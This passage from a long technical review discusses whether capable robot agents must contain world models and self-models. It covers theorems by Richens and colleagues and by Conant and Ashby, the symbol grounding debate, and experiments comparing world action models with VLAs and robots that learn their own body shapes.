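A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, because each attempt adds two conditions and the opening commitment adds one. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.32/90), or about 0.06. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If p is 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than p itself. A humanoid that falls on one step in a hundred could therefore satisfy the theorem with a model in which it never falls.

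The argument fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose the robot has two grips and its only goal is to hold the cup at the next step. Either grip is optimal if both work with probability 0.1, and also if both work with probability 0.9. The robot can behave identically in both cases, so nobody could infer the probability from its choices. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent with one-step goals needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to succeed.

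"One step" describes the agent's goals, not how it computes, so a VLA that never simulates anything still falls under the theorem if it can reach goals that take many steps. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents and that this favours architectures with an explicit world model. The second conclusion is weaker, because if every sufficiently capable VLA contains a world model anyway, its designers may not need to build one in. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof does not show whether the agent uses the encoded model to plan.

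They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With bets of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.03 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals and so broke the regret bound. Because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, the test shows that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

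### Weaker assumptions and weaker conclusions

No humanoid will perform near-optimally on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state exceeds any fixed regret bound once the goals are deep enough. Their guarantees therefore apply to single transitions. If a robot does well on goals that depend on closing its hand around a cup, its model of that transition must be accurate, but its model of opening a door may be completely wrong.

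*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and similarly concludes that the agent needs to draw only the distinctions its tasks test. This makes the theory more realistic but less surprising. For example, a robot that only stacks boxes needs a world model only of stacking boxes.

Another problem is that robots see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to hidden states and to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires δ below 0.5, because an agent with more leeway could decide every bet by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing.

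Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its opening bet the agent can move at random until it has made all its attempts. It needs to know some arithmetic and the one probability in the bet, but not how to reach any particular state. The result might no longer hold if the agent were penalized for slowness. It also doesn't carry over to goals about what the agent observes. A robot whose goal is a camera image of a clean table needs to know what will look clean, which is not always the same as what will be clean.

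### The good regulator theorem

The claim that control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, such as a thermostat or a robot's balance controller. Some writers still take the title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model but rejects attempts to derive consciousness from that requirement.

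Conant and Ashby measured good regulation by the entropy of the outcome:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. According to the theorem as stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest of the regulators that minimise entropy must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Roughly, this means the regulator's state is a coarse copy of the system's state. If a robot is holding a tray level, for example, each tilt goes with one correcting wrist movement. A robot that alternated between two equally good corrections for the same tilt would regulate just as well but be needlessly complicated, so the theorem does not cover it.

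*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that Conant and Ashby proved their result only for the simplest good regulators, although their own title refers to every good regulator. Richens and colleagues raise the more damaging objection that the "model" can be a constant. A robot that has to stand still on a level floor might do so by locking every joint, whatever its sensors register. Its rule assigns the same action to every state, which counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense but contains no information about the state. The same robot would lose the bets in the newer theorem, because it could not change sides as k rises.

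Virgo and colleagues repaired the older theorem by changing what "model" means. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment can start in an acceptable state and stay in acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings arrive. The beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the robot with locked joints. They also depend partly on the observer, since another observer could choose a different standard of what is acceptable and attribute different beliefs. The theorem covers every good regulator, but it gives an engineer little reason to expect that a good regulator will contain a useful world model.

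### What the theorems imply about self-models

In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the agent is only a policy. A humanoid's motors, gears and fingers are part of the environment, as are the objects it handles. A robot that meets the theorem's conditions must therefore encode how its own body responds to commands, at least as far as its goals depend on those responses.

A system need not encode facts about its body separately. A policy for the worn arm may contain the number 0.8 as a fact about the arm, or it may have learned a suitable command for each distance. Both versions win the same bets. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) shows how to derive a model of the environment from a joint model of agent and environment by merging some of its states. A system could have the joint model without separating the environment from the agent in this way.

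Nayebi's result about memory comes closer to showing that robots need self-models. Suppose a robot sees the same cup from the same angle on two days, but on the second day its wrist is so worn that most grips fail. If it has to bet each day on whether its grip will succeed, its memory must differ between the two days, or it will lose one of the bets. In this limited sense, a robot whose tasks depend on its condition has to keep track of that condition. But its memory would only need to record that grips are currently failing, without representing the wrist or the robot as its owner.

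Nayebi also proves that when tasks fall into separate groups, an agent that does well on all of them must retain the information that each group needs. The agent could hold all this information mixed together in a single memory, so the result, called "informational modularity", does not prove that an agent needs a self-contained module for its body.

Wear also breaks the original theorem's assumption that probabilities stay the same. An engineer could treat the amount of wear as part of the state, but the theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can return to any earlier one. The robot cannot see wear directly, and a worn gear never becomes new. Nayebi's memory result does not require either of these last two assumptions.

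An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt is more relevant to a changing body. They proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Damage to a robot's joint is one example. A robot that can tell a weak wrist from a slippery cup can predict whether it will have trouble with the next object. This is a practical reason to represent the body separately from the rest of the world, but nobody has proved that a robot must do so.

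An agent needs the label "me" even less. Virgo and colleagues' theorem also applies to agents that regulate their own internal state, such as their temperature, and even then the beliefs an observer can attribute to them are about the environment. A robot that works beside an identical robot does need to tell itself apart from the other, because it will make mistakes if it confuses the two pairs of arms. It could do this with only the information that one pair moves when it sends commands and the other doesn't.

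### Whether words need senses to have meaning

These theorems don't restrict how an agent acquires its knowledge, so an agent that learned every probability from a book would satisfy them as well as one that learned from physical experience. The case for a body must therefore rest on other arguments, some of which concern meaning.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem: how can the symbols that a computer program manipulates by rules mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret them? According to Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Harnad and others answered that a symbol has meaning only if the senses connect it causally to what it stands for, so "red" must be grounded in seeing red. On this view, a model trained only on text doesn't mean anything by "cup", while a robot that sees and grasps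 cups might.

The best reply is that text already has connections to the world. A language model learned the word "cup" from sentences written by people who had seen cups. Chalmers compares this to how people can think about Barack Obama after only reading about him. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that language models depend on this human grounding but says they circumvent Harnad's problem rather than solve it. That objection is fair if meaning has to originate in the system, but by the same standard much of what people know from reading is borrowed too.

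*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes how the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding, including referential grounding, which links a word to the thing it refers to, and sensorimotor grounding, which links it to perception and movement. A language model might have referential grounding through its human sources and still lack sensorimotor grounding, which a robot's cameras and joints can supply.

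In a January 2023 lecture, Chalmers first gave his own argument against the broader thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He starts with a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental imagery. Such a being seems conceivable, at least if it thinks only about arithmetic. Chalmers assumes that whatever is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, and he finds no such reason in current theories of mind. Some theories tie all concepts to the senses or to bodily action, but Chalmers argues that the evidence supports this for only some concepts.

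The weak point is the step from a pure thinker being conceivable to its being possible. Research could show that thinking depends on some process that requires senses, which would make a pure thinker impossible. Chalmers admits this and calls the arguments far from conclusive. He also thinks that a human born without senses would very likely never develop thought. He therefore concludes only that some thinker could lack senses, and senses may still be the only practical way for many systems to develop thought.

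Chalmers concedes that a thinker without senses could not fully possess concepts such as red, or perhaps walking and dancing, or fully grasp how to ride a bicycle. It could still have a structural understanding of them, like that of someone who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen any.

### Whether a body improves performance

A system could pass every test and still lack meaning in Harnad's sense, so test scores cannot settle that dispute. Other arguments for bodies and senses imply that systems with and without them will differ in ability.

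The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted robots to have bodies but not world models. According to Richens and colleagues, his "Intelligence without representation" (1991) proposed that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops between perception and action. This assumes that a robot can sense the information it needs when it needs it. That is often true, and planners that replan after each new camera image also rely on it.

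But a camera cannot show what has not happened yet, such as whether a grip will hold when the robot lifts the cup. Richens and colleagues' theorem strengthens this objection by showing that loops that succeed at long sequences of goals must encode the relevant probabilities. Brooks could still answer that information spread through a set of well-tuned reactions is not a representation in any interesting sense. The theorem cannot refute that, because it does not specify how the agent uses the information. Researchers can, however, measure whether robots that predict explicitly do better than robots that only react.

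The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for world models and against relying on text. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" proposed machines that learn how the world works largely by observing it and predicting latent states, an approach that V-JEPA 2 later applied to video. In an essay that year, Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote that language models have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of" and that their common sense is shallow. The case depends on text leaving out much of what people know about the physical world, and on a machine being able to learn this by predicting what its sensors will register.

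Even if both premises are true, they support learning from sensory data more than having a body. V-JEPA 2, for instance, learned mostly from video of events it took no part in. LeCun's argument would need another premise to show that a robot needs its own experience, namely that acting teaches something that watching others act does not. The obvious candidate is the link between a command and its effect. Ordinary video leaves this out, but recordings from another robot contain it.

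Chalmers challenges the premise about text. He cites studies in which language models trained on text about colours arranged the colours in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images. He also notes that GPT-4's scores on standardised exams were much the same with and without image training. He therefore predicts that two sufficiently powerful models given the same information, one as images and the other as text, should do about equally well on tasks posed in text.

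Chalmers's prediction depends heavily on the condition that the information be the same. A G1 with 29 joints and a controller that runs 200 times a second produces 5,800 joint angles every second, which someone could write out as text, but nobody does. The prediction also covers only answers to written questions, not physical tasks such as catching a falling cup. If he is right, a body is valuable mainly as a way of collecting data that nobody would otherwise record. To test this on physical tasks, researchers would need to train two systems on the same recordings of commands and their effects, let only one of them act for itself during training, and then give both the same robot to control.

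## Experiments comparing robots that predict with robots that only react

Theory doesn't settle whether explicit prediction helps a robot. In 2026 several groups tested this by comparing WAMs with VLAs, in simulation and on real robots. The WAMs often did better, sometimes by a wide margin, especially on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. But a WAM usually differs from a VLA in three ways at once.

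### Three explanations for one advantage

Suppose a WAM picks up a cup in a kitchen that was not in its training data, and a VLA fails. The reason may be video pretraining, since the WAM's starting network was trained on videos of hands closing and cups tipping over, while the VLA's was trained mostly on still images and text. Or it may be the prediction objective, since the WAM also had to predict upcoming camera frames while learning from robot recordings, which may have given it a better internal description of how objects move. The reason may also be run-time imagination, in which the WAM computes something about the future during the reach and uses it to produce its movements.

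Engineers would respond to each explanation differently. If the advantage comes from pretraining, they should change the starting network. If it comes from the training objective, they can train with video prediction and then leave prediction out of the running robot, which makes it much faster. If it comes from imagination while the robot runs, the robot has to spend computing time on prediction with every action chunk.

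| Explanation | What an experiment should change | What it should hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Video pretraining | Whether the starting network learned from video or from still images and text | Architecture, robot data, objective and use of predictions at run time |
| Prediction objective | Whether training on robot data includes predicting future frames | Starting network, robot data and the way the robot computes its actions |
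| Run-time imagination | Whether the part of the network that computes actions can use a predicted future | Starting network, robot data and objective |

### DreamZero on new tasks and in new places

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero, which generates video and actions together, on about 500 hours of teleoperation of the AgiBot G1. The operators did a wide variety of jobs, rather than repeating a few, in 22 places including homes, shops and offices. The researchers compared DreamZero with two versions each of two VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. One version started from a vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data, and the other had already been trained on thousands of hours of recordings of various robots. The researchers then trained all four on the same 500 hours as DreamZero.

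Every test took place in a new location with new objects. The score is task progress, which gives partial credit for an unfinished task. Ye and colleagues ran a separate comparison on a Franka arm, using DROID, a large public collection of recordings of that arm.

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G1, 10 tasks from the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near zero |
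| AgiBot G1, 10 new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Below 1% |
| Franka arm, 20 new tasks | 49% | 33% | Not tested |

On the AgiBot, DreamZero made more than twice the progress of the best VLA. Each row covers 80 attempts per model. The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin, though the VLAs' earlier training may have included some of these. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

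Partial credit makes the new tasks look easier than they were. On the Franka arm, DreamZero completed nine of its 40 attempts at new tasks (22.5%), compared with five of 40 for GR00T (12.5%) and three of 40 for π0.5 (7.5%). Differences this small could be due to chance. DreamZero's advantage shrank when the models were trained further on one job. It was clearly better at packing fruit, but about level with the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables.

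DreamZero can also learn from video that contains no robot commands, which an ordinary VLA can't use because it learns only from pairs of observations and actions. Ye and colleagues recorded 72 demonstrations of nine of the new tasks, either as 20 minutes of video of a different two-armed robot called YAM or as 12 minutes of video of people, and used them to train only the video prediction. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the robot video and to 54.3% with the human video. The uncertainty is large, though. The standard errors are 7.6 points for the original model and 10.4 for the one trained on human video, so the gain of 16 points is only about 1.2 times its own standard error if the two averages are independent.

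DreamZero adapted to the YAM robot after 30 minutes of play, in 55 recordings. The robot could then follow instructions about objects missing from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Both robots have two arms with simple grippers, which probably made the adaptation easier. Ye and colleagues expect robots with more degrees of freedom to need more play data, although a humanoid might make up for this by learning more from videos of people.

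Network size does not explain DreamZero's advantage over VLAs. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter DreamZero made 50% progress and the 5-billion-parameter version made 21%, while VLAs of both sizes made none. But these VLAs lacked video pretraining, the prediction objective and run-time imagination, so the result supports the combination of all three without showing which of them matters.

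### ω-0 on a real humanoid

Li and colleagues tested ω-0, which predicts latent states instead of video, on a humanoid with legs. The 11 household tasks included mopping a floor, moving a towel from a basket to a washing machine, and closing a drawer with a knee. Ten of them need the legs or torso as well as the arms. For each method, the researchers trained a single policy on the same real-robot demonstrations of all the tasks, then tested it ten times per task.

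| Method | Type | Attempts completed | Subtasks completed (of 41) | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Imitation | 8.2% | 10.6 | 32.4% |
| Diffusion Policy | Imitation | 15.5% | 14.8 | 40.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 22.7% | 19.7 | 49.8% |
| EgoVLA | VLA | 25.5% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 27.3% | 20.9 | 52.8% |
| InternVLA-M1 | VLA | 31.8% | 21.8 | 55.6% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 37.1% | 22.3 | 57.8% |
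| DiT4DiT | WAM | 43.6% | 23.1 | 61.0% |
| ψ-0 | VLA for humanoids | 44.5% | 23.6 | 59.6% |
| ω-0, head camera only | WAM | 79.1% | 35.8 | 88.7% |
| ω-0, with a room camera for five tasks | WAM | 81.8% | 36.7 | 90.3% |

ω-0 won easily, but the other two WAMs did no better than ψ-0, a VLA built for humanoids. So prediction can't be the whole story.

Li and colleagues measured how much prediction contributes by retraining ω-0 without the prediction objective or the connection through which predicted features reach the actions. Success with the head camera fell from 79.1% to 64.5%. This loss of about 15 points is less than half of ω-0's lead of about 35 points over ψ-0, so most of the lead must have other causes. Two possible causes are ω-0's use of a single controller for the whole body, whereas ψ-0 has a separate one for the legs, and its earlier training on human movements replayed by a simulated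 robot. A method for joining successive action chunks smoothly, which GR00T ran without, added seven points. Removing proprioception lowered ω-0's success more than removing prediction did, to 60.9%.

Prediction appeared to matter more in unfamiliar conditions. It raised success from 66.7% to 83.3% with new objects and from 15% to 79.5% in new rooms. However, the test in new rooms used only two tasks, and one of the figures for new objects must be wrong. Li and colleagues count every completed task as 100% progress, so average progress can't be lower than the success rate, but they report 63.3% progress and 66.7% success without prediction. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. The experiment also removed the objective and the run-time features together, so it can't show which of them helped.

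### Existing models under altered conditions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compared finished models on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus (one arm) and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus (two arms). Both test the models on tasks they have learned, but change the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the clutter on the table.

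The two benchmarks ranked the models differently. On the two-arm benchmark, the WAM LingBot-VA completed 74.2% of the altered tasks and π0.5 completed 58.6%. On the one-arm benchmark, π0.5 completed 85.7%, ahead of the WAMs Cosmos-Policy (82.2%) and GE-Act (80.3%). Zhang and colleagues give training data as one reason. π0.5 had learned from many kinds of robot and from web images with questions and captions, while Cosmos-Policy was trained on 185 demonstrations of the tasks directly after video pretraining. They conclude that varied data can make up for the lack of an explicit world model. LingBot-VA fits this contrast less well, because it was trained on 16,000 hours of robot recordings.

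The WAMs performed best when the image changed but the geometry did not. LingBot-VA succeeded in 80.9% of trials with image noise and 87.9% with extra clutter, but only 28.9% with a moved camera and 36.2% with a new starting pose. This could be a serious weakness in a humanoid, whose camera moves with every step, unless its training data include such movement.

Small differences in score between finished models mean little. The older VLA π0 scored 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus in the benchmark's published results but 69.4% when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves. That gap is as large as LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 on the other benchmark. LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds to compute each chunk in its RoboTwin configuration, compared with 63 milliseconds for π0.5. Its configuration for real robots takes about half a second, but the 74.2% score came from the slower RoboTwin configuration.

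### Whether a robot has to imagine while it acts

To separate the effect of learning to predict video from the effect of generating it at run time, researchers have to build several versions of one model. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast-WAM*, using Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and a smaller network for actions. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training, but on the robot it processes only the current image. Two other versions also generate future video at run time, and a fourth never learns to predict the robot's video.

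| Version | Prediction objective | Run-time imagination | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Actions only | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the video-prediction objective from training lowered scores by eight points on RoboTwin and four on LIBERO, while skipping video generation before acting made almost no difference. The results were similar when a real robot folded towels, where the version trained without the objective succeeded only 10% of the time, far less often than the others. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds for each chunk of actions, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be valuable mainly during training. π0.5, which was trained on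 a large amount of robot data, still folded towels fastest and most reliably.

However, these tests closely resembled the training data. For RoboTwin, the models had trained on 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes and 2,500 in clean ones, and the tests used the same two kinds of scene. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions. They kept Yuan and colleagues' network and training settings and changed only whether the part that computes actions had access to the part that represents the future.

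| Test in simulation | With access to the future | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (LIBERO) | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Altered conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, with no data about them | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after video of them without commands | 69.9% | 5.9% |

On familiar tasks, the two versions performed almost equally, as Yuan and colleagues had found. On everything else, access to the predicted future helped. The gap is largest in the last row, where it is also easiest to explain. Video without commands trains only the part of the network that predicts images, so if the part that computes actions can't read those predictions, the robot can't use what it learned from the video. This also makes DreamZero's uncertain gain from 12 minutes of human video more believable.

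In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with the same video generator. They trained on DROID, which contains 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes, and tested pick-and-place tasks in new simulated scenes. A model that generated the future succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, a Fast-WAM model in 9.2% and π0.5 in 65%. On a real arm, with 20 attempts at each of three tasks, the model that generated the future succeeded in 80% of attempts and the Fast-WAM model in 13.3%. The Fast-WAM model often moved objects unrelated to the instruction.

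When Kapoor and colleagues trained on LIBERO instead and tested altered versions of its tasks, imagination added only three to seven points. The training data probably explain the difference. LIBERO's demonstrations cover 40 simulated tasks, so the policy may be able to choose the right action from the current image and the instruction alone. In DROID, people use the same arm for many purposes in hundreds of places, so a policy that can't narrow down what should happen next can go wrong in many more ways.

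*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of designs. In each pair, only one design could use the future it generated when choosing actions. Using the generated future raised success rates by 15 to 16 points on LIBERO-Plus, but lowered them by two to four points on familiar tabletop tasks with a simulated GR-1 humanoid.

They disagree with Yuan and colleagues about how much the video-prediction objective helps. In their experiments, adding video prediction to training lowered success on the humanoid's familiar tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus it raised success only from 78.0% to 81.2%. Yuan and colleagues had found gains of four to eight points on familiar tasks. The two groups used different networks and benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues' network began as a video generator, and it may lose some of what it learned from video if it trains only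 on actions, though neither group tested this.

Prediction can help a network that was not first trained to generate video. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* reports consistent gains from adding predicted images to VLAs. It finds that the best way to add them depends on the length of the task, the amount of visual change and the number of demonstrations.

### How much of the future a robot needs

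Generating video takes time, so Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the process a policy needs. Their model turns random noise into video in ten steps. They ran only the first step, when the future frames are still pure noise, and used the resulting features for the whole action chunk. The policy still beat a version without future frames by 8 to 90 points in four tests on one group of LIBERO tasks. The other nine steps added at most two points.

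The noise contains no information about the cup or the kitchen. But as the network processes it together with the current image and the instruction, it computes features for each future frame, which the policy can use before any picture is generated. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros or with learned values, the average score across three tests fell from about 94% to between 53% and 55%. They attribute the drop to pretraining, because the video generator had been trained on noisy frames and never on these replacements. Simple-WAM, their system built on this idea, takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for full generation and 62 for no future. On a real two-armed robot with altered lighting, layout and background, it succeeded in 69.2% of attempts, compared with 25.2% for the version without a future.

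Kapoor and colleagues had more trouble with a single step. When they trained a policy on features from independently drawn noise, it fitted the DROID recordings poorly. The noise may correspond to a future in which the gripper closes early, while in the recorded actions it closes late, so the policy learns from mismatched pairs. To correct this, they work backwards from each recorded future to the noise that would have produced it, and train on that noise. With this change, a single step gave 93.3% success in simulation and 85% on the real arm. Zhou and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their training also includes partly noisy versions of the recorded future.

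The exact appearance of the predicted future seems to matter little. When Tang and colleagues mixed noise into the generated frames while the policy was running, its actions changed by less than 1%. But when they swapped the order of the future frames, success fell by 24 to 32 points in unfamiliar conditions and by 6 to 11 in familiar ones, so the policy apparently relies more on the order of events than on their appearance. In a related result from ω-0, a different image encoder made the predictions more accurate, but the robot became hesitant and its success fell to 63.6%. *ImageWAM* (2026) uses features from an image-editing network instead of future video.

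None of these policies uses prediction to compare alternative actions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests this by having a VLA propose eight candidate actions and a world model choose among them. Success on 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. An untrained predictor in the same role did worse than the VLA alone, so the gain came from what the world model had learned. On new variants of familiar objects, success rose from 25% to 49%. With new kinds of object or motion, it stayed near zero because the VLA proposed no good actions for the world model to choose.

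### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

The matched comparisons give good evidence that giving a policy information about the future at run time helps it in unfamiliar conditions, and they show that this information can be far cruder than a video. The prediction objective helps in most settings, but not all. Much of this evidence relies on one video generator, Wan2.2, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger networks or for networks trained on extensive robot data.

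No experiment has yet isolated the effect of video pretraining. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) replaces a vision-language model with a video generator inside one framework, but it adds the prediction objective at the same time. Yuan and colleagues' towel-folding result suggests that video pretraining is not enough by itself, since the version that scored only 10% also started from the video generator. To measure the effect of video pretraining, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture twice, once on video and once on still images and text, which is expensive.

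Studies of behaviour can't fill this gap. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that WAMs often disturb fewer irrelevant objects than VLAs and contain more features related to the future, but it compares public models in simulation and describes its evidence as associative.

Many models score above 95% on the standard LIBERO simulation tasks, which leaves little room to tell them apart. A simulation can also be paused while a slow policy computes, but a real humanoid that has started to tip over keeps falling. The arms in these benchmarks don't have to balance and their motors don't wear out, so high scores can't show whether prediction helps a robot stay upright or adjust to a weakened wrist. Tang and colleagues did check their findings against real recordings, but they didn't run the policies on a robot. They only measured how closely the policies' outputs matched the demonstrators' actions,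 and access to the future raised the share of close matches from 51.8% to 53.8%.

A decisive experiment would use one real humanoid and six policies, three pretrained on video and three on images and text. Within each group, one policy would learn only actions, a second would also learn to predict but not use its predictions at run time, and a third would learn to predict and use its predictions at run time. All six would share the same architecture, robot recordings, amount of training, cameras, proprioception and low-level controller. The researchers would test the policies at equal response times and again at each policy's natural speed, to show the effect of the time spent predicting. The tests would include new rooms, new tasks and a change to the body, such as a weight on one wrist.

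Such an experiment would also need many more trials than usual. Researchers need about 350 attempts per policy to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%. Li and colleagues made 110 per method, and Ye and colleagues made 80 per model for each set of AgiBot tasks. Researchers should also train each policy several times, because two networks with identical designs and data can turn out differently.

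## Experiments in which robots learn models of their own bodies

In the comparisons of WAMs and VLAs, no robot's body changed during testing. Other researchers study how a robot can learn about its body, and whether it can learn again after the body changes. They train an explicit self-model, a separate simulation or network that people can inspect and correct. An ordinary policy may contain something similar that nobody planned. Depending on the experiment, the robot has to learn how its parts connect, what space they fill, how they respond to commands, or which of the bodies in view is its own.

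### How the parts connect

In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints but gave it no description of how its parts fitted together. The robot had no camera and had to infer its structure from the way its body tilted when it moved.

The robot first made a random movement and recorded the tilt. Its software built 15 candidate self-models, small physics simulations with the robot's parts arranged in different ways, and adjusted them to fit the recording. It then searched for the movement on which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot made that movement next. Suppose three candidates predict that moving one joint will tilt the body by 5, 5 and 6 degrees, and that moving another will tilt it by 2, 9 and 15 degrees. The second movement is more informative because any result will contradict at least two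 of the candidates. Bongard told Scientific American that the process was roughly like natural selection among self-models. After 16 movements, the software used the best model to plan a way of walking.

Bongard and colleagues ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that chose movements at random, using the same number of movements and about as much computation. The informative movements led to the correct arrangement of parts in 13 runs, and the random ones in seven and eight. That difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer after the robot lost the lower part of one leg. With informative movements, its estimate of the leg's remaining length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions. At that stage the software could change only the lengths of the parts, which made the problem easier.

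The intact robot moved by throwing its body forward like an inchworm, and the damaged one hobbled. The software worked out both movements in simulation, without practice on the real robot. Bongard and colleagues used only the best model from the 30 runs, the one whose rival candidates agreed with each other most. A robot can measure this agreement by itself, unlike its model's true error. But the two were only moderately correlated (0.43), so a robot whose candidate models all agree may still be wrong about its body.

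### What space the body fills

A robot that has learned how its parts connect may still be unable to tell whether its elbow will hit a shelf. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a network to answer that question for a small arm, using four of its joints:

distance = f(point in space, joint angles)

The output is the distance from the point to the arm's surface, so it is zero when the arm would touch the point. To check for a collision with a box, the planner enters points on the box and the planned joint angles. To reach an object, it adjusts the joint angles until the distance to points on the object is zero.

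Five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, recorded the arm in 7,888 random poses. The finished model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In 100 simulated tasks, the planner found 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid a block. The arm hit the block on three of them, which is a worrying kind of error for a robot that works near people. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) gives the learning time as about three hours. But Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report about a day of training and eight seconds per pose, which adds up to more than 17 hours for the recording alone.

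Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. A fixed camera normally shows only one side of an arm. But if the arm's base turns by 30 degrees, the camera records the same view as if it had moved 30 degrees around a stationary arm. The first two joints can therefore supply many viewpoints. For any point in space, the network predicts a density, which is above zero if the arm is there, and a visibility, which is zero if the camera can't see that point. It adds up the products along each line of sight to draw a silhouette:

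pixel brightness = Σ (density × visibility)

Training reduces the difference between this silhouette and the real one. Hu, Lin and Lipson recorded 12,000 images of a four-joint arm, each 100 by 100 pixels, and kept 2,000 of them for testing. Using the trained model, the arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around an obstacle whose position the researchers had supplied.

The method works with a single camera only if the network already contains the rotations of the first two joints. The network learned the rest. The paper's claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of how the joints move the arm is therefore an overstatement. The paper also measures the model's accuracy only by comparing silhouettes.

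A robot's model of its own body can produce good images and still be wrong about where the hand is. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in their joint axes, the lines around which the joints turn. One model had learned its axes from images, and the other from a small number of measurements of the hand's position and orientation, taken as the arm moved one joint at a time. The two models drew about equally good images, and which one scored higher depended on whether the background was white or black. But the model that learned its axes from images misplaced the hand by 34 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the other.

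Checking a plan inside the model doesn't reveal the problem either. With both models, a planner could bring the predicted hand to within about 0.03 mm of the same reaching targets. When the simulated arm carried out the plans, it missed by 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the worse one.

Self-models that learn from images also need clean images. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) added blur and two kinds of pixel noise to images of their own 3D-printed arm and to Hu, Lin and Lipson's images. The error rose to three to five times its normal level. With that much error, the model is probably less accurate than looking up the training image with the most similar joint angles. Filters brought the error back almost to normal, but the researchers had added the noise themselves and could match each filter to it.

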